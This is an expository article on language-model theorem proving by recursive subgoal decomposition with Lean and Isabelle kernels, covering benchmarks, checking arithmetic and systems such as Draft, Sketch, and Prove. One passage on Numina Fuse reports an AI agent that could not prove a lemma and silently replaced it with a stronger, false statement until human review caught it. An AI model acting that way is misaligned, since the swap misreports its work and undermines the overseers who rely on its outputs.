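# Recursive subgoal decomposition in language-model theorem proving with formal checkers

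## Proof assistants, proof sketches and the problem of compounding errors

Recursive subgoal decomposition is a method of automated theorem proving in which a language model breaks a hard mathematical statement into smaller ones, tries to prove each, and breaks up again any it cannot prove. A separate program, called a proof assistant, checks every small proof and confirms that the smaller statements together imply the original. Mathematicians and software engineers want the proofs themselves. People who work on AI safety are also interested because the method lets a machine complete thousands of dependent steps without an early mistake ruining the result, and they want to know whether the same approach could work on problems that no proof assistant can check.

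### Statements, proofs and the kernel

A proof assistant is a program in which an author writes definitions, theorems and proofs as code, in a language strict enough for a computer to check every inference. Most of the work on language models uses Lean or Isabelle. Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to Lean's reference manual, and its users have since built Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems that any new proof can cite. Isabelle is older. Its best-known tool, Sledgehammer, sends a statement to several outside theorem provers and then tries to rebuild inside Isabelle whatever proof they find. (Strictly, Isabelle supports several logics, and the version based on higher-order logic has the name Isabelle/HOL; Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of the field, warn against treating the two names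 as synonyms.)

People rarely write formal proofs by spelling out each logical inference. Instead, they use tactics, which are commands such as "rewrite this using that equation" or "argue by induction on n". The proof assistant displays a proof state, meaning the goals still open and the hypotheses available for each, and tactics transform that state until no goal remains. Some tactics replace many inferences. In Lean, `ring` proves algebraic identities by multiplying everything out, and `linarith` proves inequalities that follow from adding up multiples of known ones.

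Tactics are complicated programs and have bugs, but a faulty tactic cannot by itself get a false theorem accepted. A tactic only produces a candidate proof in a plain low-level language, and the kernel, a small core program, then accepts or rejects it. Lean's manual describes a kernel that "does nothing other than check proof terms". Because the kernel is small, outsiders can also write their own and compare the verdicts. A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer, even if it sometimes rejects a right one or runs out of time on it. Soundness here depends on the kernel's code, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, notes that Lean has had a soundness bug. Partly for that reason, Lean now ships with several independently written kernels.

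The kernel checks only that a particular formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions in use. The statement is a separate piece of code from the proof, and it can itself be wrong. Xena gives an example in two lines of Lean that define a proposition named `FermatsLastTheorem`, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. The code compiles, but the proposition is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the definition but will not accept a proof of the proposition. A statement can also have a valid proof but not mean what its readers think it means (misformalization), and no kernel can detect that.

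Both Lean and Isabelle let an author postpone a proof by writing `sorry` in its place, though a finished proof contains none. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor explain in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that Lean accepts such a declaration but issues a warning. Internally, Lean fills the gap with an axiom called `sorryAx`, in effect an assumption that the missing proof exists. Every theorem that relies on the gap also depends on this axiom, and the command `#print axioms` shows the dependence. This check is useful because, according to Lean's manual, the editor's check marks appear next to a theorem even when a lemma it cites still contains a `sorry`.

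### One inequality, two sketches

With `sorry`, a computer can check the outline of a proof before anyone has filled in the parts. A proof sketch is a formal proof whose overall structure passes the checker while its intermediate statements, the subgoals, still have `sorry` in place of a proof. Most later systems descend from *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), which gives the small example of showing that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a.

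The natural route is to complete the square. The square of a real number is never negative, so (a − 5/28)² ≥ 0. Multiplying by 28 and expanding gives 28a² − 10a + 25/28 ≥ 0. Since 25/28 is less than 1, the expression 28a² − 10a + 1 is larger still, and moving 10a to the other side gives the claim. The 2022 paper's sketch is in Isabelle and goes through five small intermediate statements. A shorter one in Lean could look like this:

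```
theorem bound (a : ℝ) : 10 * a ≤ 28 * a^2 + 1 := by
  have h1 : 0 ≤ (a - 5/28)^2 := by sorry
  have h2 : 28 * (a - 5/28)^2 = 28 * a^2 - 10 * a + 25/28 := by sorry
  linarith
```

Each `have` line introduces a subgoal. On the last line, `linarith` finds a way to add up h1 and h2 that yields the goal. Lean compiles the file with a warning about the gaps but no errors, which means that the theorem follows from h1 and h2. The Mathlib lemma `sq_nonneg`, which states that squares are never negative, closes h1, and the tactic `ring` closes h2. Both subgoals are leaves, meaning that they have direct proofs and need no further splitting.

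Now suppose the planner, the model that writes the sketch, instead drops the 1 on the right-hand side as unnecessary and sets the subgoal 28a² − 10a ≥ 0.

```
theorem bound (a : ℝ) : 10 * a ≤ 28 * a^2 + 1 := by
  have h : 0 ≤ 28 * a^2 - 10 * a := by sorry
  linarith
```

This also compiles. The inference is correct, since if 28a² is at least 10a, then so is 28a² + 1. But the subgoal is false for every a strictly between 0 and 5/14. At a = 0.1, for example, 28a² − 10a is 0.28 − 1 = −0.72. The lowest value of 28a² − 10a is −25/28, so adding 1 would keep it positive, but the planner dropped that term. A false subgoal is a statement like this one, which would complete the proof if it were true, but is not.

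The checker has confirmed that the theorem holds if h holds, but nothing has confirmed h. The sketch now goes to the prover, the model or program that writes the formal proof of a single statement. Because h is false, the kernel will reject every proof the prover tries until its budget runs out, and the `sorry` will remain. The planner's mistake therefore wastes time and computation on a proof that nobody can finish, but it never produces a false theorem.

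However, when a prover runs out of time, the timeout doesn't show whether the subgoal is false or merely difficult to prove. Here, plugging in a few values of *a* is enough to tell. For a statement about, say, infinite families of geometric objects, there may be no such quick test.

False subgoals also turn up in serious work. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao et al., 2026) describes software for supervising teams of AI agents, used among other things on a formal proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a result about sets that contain a line segment in every direction. One agent, unable to prove a lemma (a subgoal stated separately so that other proofs can cite it), replaced its statement with a stronger one that was false. As in the second sketch above, the new subgoal was stronger than the theorem required. A mathematician caught the change in review. After several such episodes, the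 team had its reviewing agent search for counterexamples first.

### miniF2F, PutnamBench and pass@k

The field uses two collections of competition problems as benchmarks. One, *MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021), contains 488 statements split evenly between a validation set and a test set, and scores normally refer to the test set. The test set has 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and 60 from two American school competitions; the rest are school-level or early undergraduate exercises, graded by difficulty where possible. "F2F" stands for "formal to formal", meaning that the system receives each problem in formal code and must return a formal proof, so the benchmark does not test translation from English. Some problems became easier when they were formalized, because where a competition says "find all x such that…", the formal version usually contains the answer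 and asks only for a proof that it is right. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) identified 16 statements that cannot be proved as written and issued a corrected second version. Scores on the two versions are not interchangeable.

PutnamBench is the harder collection. Its problems come from the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition for North American undergraduates, where the median score is typically zero out of 120. *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) began with 640 problems in Lean and Isabelle, and UT Austin's *PutnamBench* page now lists 672 in Lean, so percentages from different years are based on slightly different totals. One of the easiest problems asks for a proof that any product ab, with a and b at least 2, equals xy + xz + yz + 1 for some positive integers x, y and z. Choosing x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1 lets `linarith`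 and `ring` complete the proof. In 2024, this was the only Lean problem GPT-4 solved, with ten tries per problem. On the Isabelle version, Draft, Sketch, and Prove solved four of the 640 problems, and Sledgehammer alone solved three.

Those numbers are now out of date. By September 2026 several systems had reported solving all 672 Lean problems in PutnamBench, and Asher and colleagues describe miniF2F as effectively solved too. In *Aleph prover* (2026), Logical Intelligence reports an average of about 18 theorems or lemmas per PutnamBench proof, and 28 problems whose formal statement did not match the English one, all since corrected in the official collection. The benchmarks remain useful for comparing methods from the same period, but they can no longer distinguish the best systems.

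Papers usually report results on both as pass@k, the share of problems solved when the system may make k attempts at each. The 2021 baseline on miniF2F, GPT-f working in Lean, proved 24.6% of the test problems at pass@1 and 29.2% at pass@8. Counting a problem as solved when any attempt succeeds is legitimate because the proof assistant can identify a correct proof without an answer key, so the extra attempts require only computation.

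Pass@k scores depend on what counts as one attempt. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) distinguish independent runs, which k should count, from rounds of revision within a run, which it does not. The prover in *Goedel-Architect* (2026) writes one plan per problem and revises it up to 16 times. Its first plans solved 200 PutnamBench problems (29.8%), and by the sixteenth revision the total was 508 (75.6%), all reported as pass@1. Aleph averaged 2,538 calls to the Lean checker per problem and made 37,061 on one of them. Two pass@1 scores may therefore reflect very different amounts of work, and comparing them without accounting for that work gives little evidence of which method is better.

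### Why long chains of steps tend to fail

Outside formal mathematics, language models do badly on long chains of dependent steps. The chance that every step is right falls as the number of steps grows, which is usually called error compounding. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long algorithmic puzzles, reports that accuracy drops quickly with the number of steps even when every step is simple. The errors in these puzzles cluster on a few hard steps, and a majority vote over many samples does not help once a model is consistently wrong on one of them. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how errors spread in agents that work with databases and code. A missing filter or a wrong ID stays in the agent's working notes, later steps reuse it as if it were correct, and the final output can be internally consistent but entirely wrong.

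How steeply success falls with length is less settled than people often assume. The textbook model assumes that each step fails independently, so the chance of success shrinks exponentially with length. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls this a useful null model and not a confirmed law. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested it on chains of 20 linked software tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the tasks individually, which would predict about 35% for full chains. It passed 72.7% of the chains, well above that prediction but still well below its rate on single tasks. Part of the difference from the prediction comes from lenient grading, since the benchmark checks only the last task and the earlier results that later tasks depend on. Part of it seems real, because a model that passes the early tasks in a given setting tends to pass the later ones too.

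Given the problem of compounding errors, the provers' results are surprising. Aleph's PutnamBench proofs average 924 lines, and the longest has 7,598, yet in none of them did an early mistake spoil the end result. Splitting a problem into pieces might be enough to explain this, or the splitting might work only because a sound checker verifies every piece.

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, were interested in this question before the provers existed. In 2016 Paul Christiano described HCH (short for "Humans Consulting HCH"), an idealised scheme in which a person answers a hard question by passing sub-questions to copies of themselves, who may delegate in turn. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this into a training method called iterated amplification. A person splits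 a question, copies of a model answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. The model learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with the slightly better model. A theorem prover that delegates subgoals also splits problems among limited reasoners, but its kernel checks the proof, whereas amplification was designed for questions with no such checker. The 2018 scheme treats the person's combined answer as the standard, and its experiments covered only five toy tasks, with a hand-written algorithm splitting the questions instead of a person.

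## How the odds of a correct long proof change when every step is checked

Suppose a proof has n steps, all of which must be right, and a model gets each step right independently with probability p. Without checking, the whole proof is right with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, that is about 0.37 for 100 steps and about 0.00004 for 1,000.

The chance that a chain of steps is correct depends heavily on whether the steps' errors are independent. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a mathematical treatment of building reliable systems from unreliable parts, gives bounds for when they may not be. The chance is at least one minus the sum of the steps' error rates, and at most the reliability of the weakest step. For 100 steps that are each 99% reliable, it could be anywhere from 0 to 99%.

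### Checking each leaf

Suppose a sound checker checks every attempt at a leaf, and the prover retries after each failure. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the prover closes a given leaf within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A leaf takes 1/p attempts on average, so n leaves take n/p.

If a proof has 20 leaves and each attempt at a leaf succeeds independently with probability p = 0.3, a single unchecked run gets all twenty right about 3.5 times in 10¹¹. If each leaf is checked and retried until it succeeds, the twenty take about 67 attempts on average. A real system has to cap the attempts per leaf. The probability of finishing all twenty is about 30% with a cap of 8 attempts, 94% with 16, and 99.98% with 32.

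Checking each step separately greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. If the prover writes all twenty steps at once and the kernel checks only the finished proof, an accepted proof is just as trustworthy, but the prover has to get every step right in the same attempt. That takes p⁻ⁿ attempts on average, or about 29 billion. When each step is checked separately, a failure on step 12 means retrying only step 12. Splitting the proof without checking the pieces leaves the odds at pⁿ, unless the smaller pieces are easier to prove.

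### When the grader can be wrong

Outside formal mathematics, the judge is usually a grader, a person or model that can be mistaken. Suppose it accepts every right answer and also accepts a wrong one with probability f. An attempt is right and accepted with probability p, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f, so an accepted leaf is wrong with probability

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.3 and f = 0.05, about 10% of accepted leaves are wrong, and twenty accepted leaves are all correct only about 11% of the time. Nothing in the run reveals these errors. It finishes in about 60 attempts, slightly fewer than with the sound checker, because the unsound checker accepts some wrong proofs.

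Harder leaves make this worse. At p = 0.03, 62% of the answers the same grader accepts are wrong, whereas a sound checker would still accept only correct answers but need ten times as many attempts as at p = 0.3. For a 99% chance that all twenty leaves are correct at p = 0.3, the grader can accept at most about one in 4,600 wrong answers. For a thousand leaves, the limit is about one in 230,000.

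Aksu puts the same relation in terms of odds. If a verifier accepts right answers with probability β and wrong ones with probability α, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by β/α. The grader above has a ratio of 1/0.05, or 20. A second grader whose mistakes are independent of the first one's multiplies the odds by 20 again, and a perfect checker has an infinite ratio. For twenty leaves at p = 0.3:

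| Who judges the work | Prover's attempts, on average | Chance that the finished result is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, one run | 20 | 3.5 in 10¹¹ |
| One grader per leaf, f = 0.05 | 60 | 11% |
| Two independent graders per leaf | 66 | 89% |
| Three independent graders per leaf | 67 | 99.4% |
| A sound checker per leaf | 67 | 100% |
| A sound checker, whole proof only | 29 billion, each 20 leaves long | 100% |

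On this arithmetic, a few mediocre graders are nearly as good as a kernel. Aksu extends the argument to recursion with a tree in which every problem splits into three, four levels deep, for 121 nodes in all. Leaves are right 55% of the time and recombinations 90%. Without checking, the answer is right 15% of the time after one level of splitting, 0.3% after two, and less than once in ten million after three. Getting the full tree right 99% of the time takes seven independent verifiers at each node if each accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The number of verifiers per node grows only with the logarithm of the size of the tree. (A right answer survives all seven just 21% of the time, so there is a good deal of redoing.)

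The weak point is the assumption that the verifiers are independent. Aksu proves that no stack of verifiers reading the same evidence can beat the best single decision based on that evidence, so seven copies of one model may be little better than one. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows, in a stylised model of multi-agent systems, that a verifier starting with a fresh context at the boundary between two pieces removes more errors than a model rereading its own work, if the fresh verifier's mistakes overlap less with those of the model that wrote the answer. The paper treats this condition as a hypothesis.

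Human graders also don't always carry out a check properly. If a check passes 5% of false claims when done correctly, and people do it correctly 90% of the time, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a formula that raises the limit on false claims passed to 14.5%. At f = 0.145, twenty accepted leaves are all correct about 0.3% of the time.

Many agent systems also repair a suspect step where a prover would try again, and a bad repair can break a correct step. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) models this case. Suppose the verifier catches 80% of errors and fixes 80% of those, but also flags 10% of correct steps and breaks 10% of those. Steps that were 95% reliable become 97.3% reliable, and the success rate on a ten-step task rises from 60% to 76%. Steps that were already 99% reliable drop to 98.65%, because the false alarms now break more steps than the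 repairs fix. A kernel can't cause this kind of damage, because rejecting a proof leaves the accepted ones unchanged.

### How big the pieces should be

A proof can be divided in ways other than into twenty separate leaves, and *Prover Agent* (Baba, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the work required depends on the size of the pieces. In its system, one language model reasons in ordinary language and another writes Lean. Whenever a direct proof fails, the first model proposes auxiliary lemmas.

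In one analysis, a theorem depends on m facts, and the model proves each with probability p per attempt, independently of the rest. A direct proof must prove all m in the same attempt, so the number of attempts needed to reach a given level of confidence grows like p⁻ᵐ. If the facts are grouped into lemmas and the system proves each lemma separately, the number grows like p⁻ˢ, where s is the number of facts in the largest lemma or the number that no lemma covers, whichever is larger. The analysis also assumes that a model is more likely to prove a combination of facts if its prompt includes those facts already proved.

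With 20 facts and p = 0.3, and not counting the final assembly, two lemmas of ten facts take about 340,000 attempts on average, and four lemmas of five facts take about 1,650. A lopsided split helps much less: one lemma of seventeen facts and three lemmas of one fact take about 770 million attempts in total. Baba and colleagues prove that, for a given number of lemmas, the split that needs the fewest attempts gives them all about the same difficulty.

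*Planning to Hammer* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by counting search steps. If a prover has b possible tactics at each step, finding a proof of L steps takes on the order of bᴸ search steps. Splitting the proof into subgoals replaces that with a sum of smaller powers of b, which is lowest when the pieces are equally long. The paper's system, Quarry, which works in the Rocq proof assistant, estimates the difficulty of every subgoal in each candidate sketch and picks the sketch whose hardest subgoal has the lowest estimated difficulty.

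Baba and colleagues also prove that below some threshold value of p, using lemmas takes no more work than a direct proof. They cite this to justify trying a direct proof first and turning to lemmas only for hard problems. The theorem supports this policy only loosely, because it doesn't specify the threshold and as stated would hold even if the threshold were zero. The policy still makes sense. A three-step proof at p = 0.9 succeeds directly 73% of the time, and asking a planner for lemmas would probably take more work than it saved.

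Neither analysis counts the cost of finding the lemmas. Both start from pieces that are true and that add up to the proof. Baba and colleagues do have a separate result for the stage when a prover has no plan yet. Their example is the claim that n² + an is even whenever a is odd. Trying a = 1 and a = 3 can suggest how the general proof should go, even if neither case appears in it. Suppose that exactly one strategy is right and the model has a probability in mind for each. A single final attempt then succeeds with probability at least

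r · exp(−H + I).

Here r is the lowest chance of finishing once the model has the right strategy, H is the entropy of its initial beliefs (how spread out they are), and I is the information the lemmas give about which strategy is right. With eight equally likely strategies, the bound is r/8 without lemmas and r/2 if the lemmas rule out all but two. The proof of the bound assumes those beliefs are calibrated, meaning that a strategy the model rates at one in eight is right one time in eight.

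Lemmas also save work because a proof can use the same lemma many times. *Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers* (Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato, 2026) compares a prover trained on fully written-out proofs with one that learns to predict a graph of lemmas and proves each lemma once. If every lemma uses the one below it twice, after twenty levels the written-out proof contains about a million copies of the bottom lemma, while the graph contains 21 lemmas. In such cases, the paper's bounds guarantee the second prover a given success rate with exponentially fewer training proofs. These bounds give sufficient numbers of training proofs, not necessarily the minimum, and a prover that could recognise repeated subproofs by itself might close the gap.

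### The planner's mistakes

The bound for the second prover has a separate term for the chance that the predicted graph lacks something the proof needs, and getting better at proving individual lemmas does not reduce it. The simple calculation needs a similar term. Let q be the probability that a sketch contains only subgoals that are true and that the prover can prove. If each sketch is drawn independently, the system needs about 1/q sketches on average to get one that qualifies.

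Suppose q is 1/4, each bad sketch contains one false subgoal among its twenty leaves, and the cap is 32 attempts per leaf. A bad sketch then takes about 95 attempts, 63 on the nineteen true leaves and 32 on the false one. Three bad sketches and a good one take about 350 attempts, five times the 67 for the good sketch alone. Lowering the cap saves attempts on false subgoals but also discards good sketches, 70% of them at 8 attempts per leaf.

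Measured rates suggest that planners fail often. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) describes a prover for statements about computer programs that tests proposed lemmas on sample inputs before trying to prove them. Depending on the setting, 32% to 46% of its runs ended because at least one lemma failed this test. In 45% to 59% of the rounds of splitting, the system couldn't prove the original statement from the proposed lemmas. The first range counts runs and the second counts rounds, so they can't be combined into a value for q. Both checks take little compute and remove many bad sketches before the prover starts on the leaves. Some false lemmas still get through, because passing the test on sample inputs doesn't prove a lemma true.

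*Hilbert* (2025) builds these retries into a recursive prover. It first asks a specialised model for four proofs of each subgoal. At p = 0.3, four attempts per leaf would prove any given leaf 76% of the time but all twenty only 0.4% of the time, so Hilbert needs a fallback. A stronger general model then tries the remaining subgoals and revises its proofs using Lean's error messages. Hilbert splits any subgoals still unproved into smaller ones, and if some remain unproved after that, it starts again with a new decomposition.

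A sound checker detects all of these failures, so they waste only computation. An unreliable grader could let the same mistakes into a finished answer. But soundness doesn't make success likely, since a checker that rejected every proof would also be sound.

*Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato, 2026) defines statistical provability as the chance that a prover finds a proof the checker accepts within a fixed number of checker calls, averaged over the problems the prover receives. For any one theorem, an ideal prover's chance is 1 if a proof exists within that limit and 0 otherwise. A real prover's chance can be close to zero even when a short proof exists.

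### When another attempt does not help

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ requires each attempt to be independent of the last. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, tested how easily a system can lose that independence. They gave two models four more attempts at each of the hard miniF2F problems that model had already failed. Qwen3.6-27B, a general model, solved 45 of 167 when it started afresh. It solved 18 when its prompt included its failed proof, and 40 when the prompt also included Lean's error message. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialised prover, solved 34 of 137 from a fresh start, 14 with its failed proof in the prompt, and 12 with the error message as well.

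Much of the harm from showing a model its failed proof seems to come from copying. DeepSeek-Prover reproduced its own failed proof in 61% of the attempts where the prompt included it. When Li and Li substituted a failed proof of a different theorem, the copying rate fell below 2% and the model solved 33 problems, about as many as from a fresh start. So a system that keeps failed proofs in its prompt may get far fewer than k distinct attempts out of k tries. Baba and colleagues found that revising failed proofs helped only when they started with the best of at least 50 drafts. When they started with a single draft or the best of ten, a hundred revisions did worse than drafting afresh.

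The chance p that a single attempt succeeds also varies from leaf to leaf. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated attempts at solving mathematics problems and at getting past models' safety training. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts k, as the formula predicts. Averaged over a whole set of problems, it often fell much more slowly, as a power of k, because a few problems had tiny success rates and stayed unsolved long after the rest were solved. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, doubling the number of attempts only roughly halves the share of problems left unsolved.

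Those hard problems lower a benchmark score by only a few points, but a single one can block a proof, because every leaf has to close. Suppose nineteen of the twenty leaves still have p = 0.3 per attempt and the last has p = 0.001. On average, the nineteen take about 63 attempts in total and the last takes 1,000. With a cap of 32 attempts per leaf, the last one closes about 3% of the time. The natural remedy is to split that leaf again, but the same planner produces the new pieces, and they may be false or too hard to prove.

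## Provers that split a proof once and reuse proved lemmas

The first provers to work from sketches divided a theorem into subgoals and ran a fixed prover on each. They could not split a difficult subgoal further, and they abandoned the sketch if any subgoal remained unproved. Draft, Sketch, and Prove started this line of work in 2022. Later systems mostly improved one of its three steps or found ways to keep the subgoals they had already proved.

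### Draft, Sketch, and Prove

The method begins with a draft, an ordinary proof in English and formulas. Jiang and colleagues either took a human solution to the problem or had a language model write 100 drafts. Their best drafts came from Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text.

Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, then translated each draft into an Isabelle sketch. Its prompt contained three worked examples, drawn at random from twenty that the team had prepared by hand, followed by the new problem and its draft. In the examples, the team had copied each sentence of the draft into the code as a comment above the lines that formalize it. Codex imitated this layout, which helped keep the sketch consistent with the draft.

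In the final step, a program that uses no language model tries to close each open subgoal with 11 standard Isabelle tactics, for up to ten seconds per tactic, and then runs Sledgehammer for up to two minutes. The theorem counts as proved only if every subgoal closes. Each problem gets 100 sketches.

On the test half of miniF2F, Jiang and colleagues measured the following:

| What they ran | Problems solved |
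|---|---|
| Sledgehammer alone | 10.4% |
| Sledgehammer and the 11 tactics, no sketch | 20.9% |
| Full method, drafts by the largest Minerva model | 38.9% |
| Full method, human drafts | 39.3% |
| Human drafts, no comments in the sketches | 36.5% |
| No drafts, and so no comments either | 34.0% |
| Human drafts, Codex writes the whole proof | 30.3% |

The last three rows are ablations, in which the team removed one part of the method and ran the rest. Removing the automated provers lowered the score the most, by 9.0 points. Codex then had to write every low-level detail itself and get all of them right in one attempt, with the consequences calculated in the previous section. Over both halves of miniF2F, this version solved 154 problems with 100 attempts per problem, while the full method solved the same number with only seven.

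Removing the drafts lowered the solve rate by 5.3 points, and removing only the comments lowered it by 2.8. Without drafts, the system's solve rate was still 13 points higher than that of the automated provers alone. So most of the method's 18-point gain came from having a sketch, and a smaller part came from first writing the argument in English.

Human drafts and Minerva's drafts were almost equally useful, differing by 0.4 points on the test set, or one problem. When the team doubled the number of sketches to 200 per problem, runs with Minerva's drafts solved 209 problems across both halves of the benchmark, against 203 with human drafts. The human-draft runs used one solution 200 times, whereas the Minerva runs used 100 different ones. For a fixed number of sketches, using as many different drafts as possible worked best.

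A draft written by a language model can lead to a formal proof when a human-written draft does not. The first problem of the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad is to prove that (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is in lowest terms for every natural number n. Minerva's draft used Euclid's algorithm. Subtracting 14n + 3 from 21n + 4 leaves 7n + 1, and 14n + 3 is twice 7n + 1 with 1 left over, so the two numbers have no common factor except 1. Isabelle's tactics could fill the gaps between these steps. The system never found a proof from the human draft, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that human solutions sometimes leave gaps too large for the automated provers to fill.

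### Why a wrong draft can still lead to a proof

Isabelle checks the sketch and the finished proof, but nothing checks the draft, which is only text in Codex's prompt. Suppose a draft for the inequality 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 completes the square but gets one coefficient of the expansion wrong. If Codex copies the mistake, the sketch contains a false subgoal and the attempt fails. If Codex writes the expansion correctly, or leaves it out and lets Sledgehammer find it, the proof can still succeed using the draft's idea of completing the square.

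Jiang and colleagues read 50 of Minerva's drafts that had ended in accepted proofs. They judged 29 entirely correct. Another 16 had a clearly wrong step, and five were nonsense that restated the conclusion. In 13 of the 21 flawed cases, the formal proof mostly did not follow the draft, and the automated provers found the argument without it. In the other eight, Codex skipped the wrong step or replaced it with a correct one.

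This sample contains only successes, so it doesn't show how often a bad draft ruins an attempt. Of the 50 problems, 23 were easy enough for the automated provers to solve without a sketch, and these account for 15 of the 21 flawed drafts. Of the 27 problems that needed a sketch, 21 had correct drafts and six had drafts with only small errors. A slightly wrong draft can therefore be useful, but there is little evidence here that a very wrong one can.

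### DSP+ and Delta Prover

Draft, Sketch, and Prove did badly at first when other groups rebuilt it in Lean. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that two such attempts solved at most 28% and 31% of miniF2F, even with newer language models. Cao, Song and colleagues blame Lean's general-purpose search tactic, `aesop`, which is weaker than Sledgehammer.

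Their own version, DSP+, keeps the three steps without training any new models. A reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering) writes the draft, and DeepSeek-V3, a general model, writes the sketch. DSP+ replaces Sledgehammer with a small model, BFS-Prover, which suggests the next tactic for a given proof state, and `aesop`, which searches through those suggestions and its own.

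Two further changes save sketches that would otherwise fail. First, the planner lists next to each subgoal the earlier facts its proof should need, because both the small model and the search do worse when given many irrelevant facts. Second, a script repairs sketches that Lean rejects. If the statement of a subgoal has a syntax error, the script comments out that line and everything that depends on it. If the error is in a proof line inside a subgoal, the script replaces that line with `sorry` and leaves the gap for the prover. This is crude but safe, since Lean still has to accept whatever remains.

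DSP+ solved 52.5% of the miniF2F test set with one attempt per problem, 74.2% with 128 attempts and 79.5% with 1,024. Switching the draft model to DeepSeek-R1 gave 80.7%, and pooling the results of six configurations gave 83.6%. The best trained prover in the comparison, which has 671 billion parameters, solved 88.9% with 8,192 attempts per problem.

As in 2022, the score depended heavily on the component that closes the leaf subgoals. Replacing BFS-Prover with a fixed list of common tactics lowered the score at 128 attempts from 74.2% to 47.5%. Leaving out the draft lowered the score relatively little, because DeepSeek-V3 could often write a good sketch directly from the formal statement. Human drafts no longer helped, and DSP+ did better without them. By investigating why some subgoals would not close, Cao and colleagues found eight miniF2F problems whose formal statements were wrong.

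On PutnamBench, though, DSP+ solved only 24 of 644 problems. Splitting problems this hard only once leaves fairly large subgoals, and BFS-Prover is a small model.

Delta Prover uses a much stronger model to prove the leaf subgoals. *Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how one general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes the plan, the sketch and the proofs, with no training on formal mathematics. The system first attempts a direct proof. When Lean rejects an attempt, the next prompt includes the failed proof, Lean's error message and any Mathlib theorems found by searching for names the model got wrong.

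If direct proof fails, Gemini writes an informal plan and turns it into a sketch, using a small extension of Lean that Zhou and colleagues built for the purpose. The extension records each subgoal with the facts available at that point, exports it as a separate statement, and later assembles the finished proofs into one file. Gemini works on each subgoal with the same repair loop. If any remain open, it receives a list of them and writes a new plan and sketch for the whole theorem. It never splits an individual subgoal further.

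Delta Prover solved 95.9% of the miniF2F test set, using up to 16,384 model calls per problem. Gemini on its own, sampling complete proofs with the same maximum, solved 49.1%. Splitting accounts for only part of that difference, because the repair loop contributes too. With the total fixed at 1,024 calls, accuracy generally rose as Zhou and colleagues used more of the calls to repair earlier attempts and fewer to make fresh ones. Li and Li found the opposite for two other models, which did better starting afresh. Gemini is stronger than either, and its prompts also contained the retrieved theorems, so the value of repair may depend heavily on the model and on what its prompts contain.

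The only test that isolates the effect of splitting uses one hard problem, the first from the 2019 Olympiad. It asks for all functions f from integers to integers such that f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b. The solutions are f(z) = 0 and f(z) = 2z + c for any integer c. Repair alone failed after 1,024 calls. With splitting, the first sketch had 83 subgoals, and Gemini closed them in about four calls each, or about 332 in total. If each call had an independent one-in-four chance of success, a prover that had to get all 83 right at once would need about 10⁵⁰ attempts. Cao and colleagues report that DSP+ proved the same problem, also from a sketch. However, Zhou and colleagues picked the problem because earlier provers had failed on it, and one problem can't show how much splitting helps in general.

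### Libraries of proved lemmas

A failed sketch usually contains some subgoals that the prover proved. The simplest systems discard those proofs. For example, Delta Prover's published pseudocode starts an empty list of solved subgoals for each new sketch, so the model may have to prove the same fact several times.

*LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes an earlier system, built on ChatGPT and Isabelle, that saves every lemma it proves in a library for use on other problems. Given a problem and a draft, ChatGPT lists statements of lemmas that might help. A search then finds similar lemmas in the library and adds them to the prompt for the formal proof. Isabelle checks the result. Lemmas that pass go into the library, and the statements of those that fail go onto a list of requests.

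A lemma written for one problem is often too specific to help with another, so a second process, the evolver, works on the library while the prover runs. It picks a lemma that it has rarely worked on and asks ChatGPT for a variation, which may replace a constant with a parameter, extend the lemma to more dimensions, pull out its main idea or make it harder. The evolver also tries to prove the outstanding requests. Isabelle checks everything it produces, and a program removes near-duplicates. By the end of the experiments, the library held 22,532 lemmas. About half were variations, 38% were answers to requests, and 11% came directly from the prover's own work.

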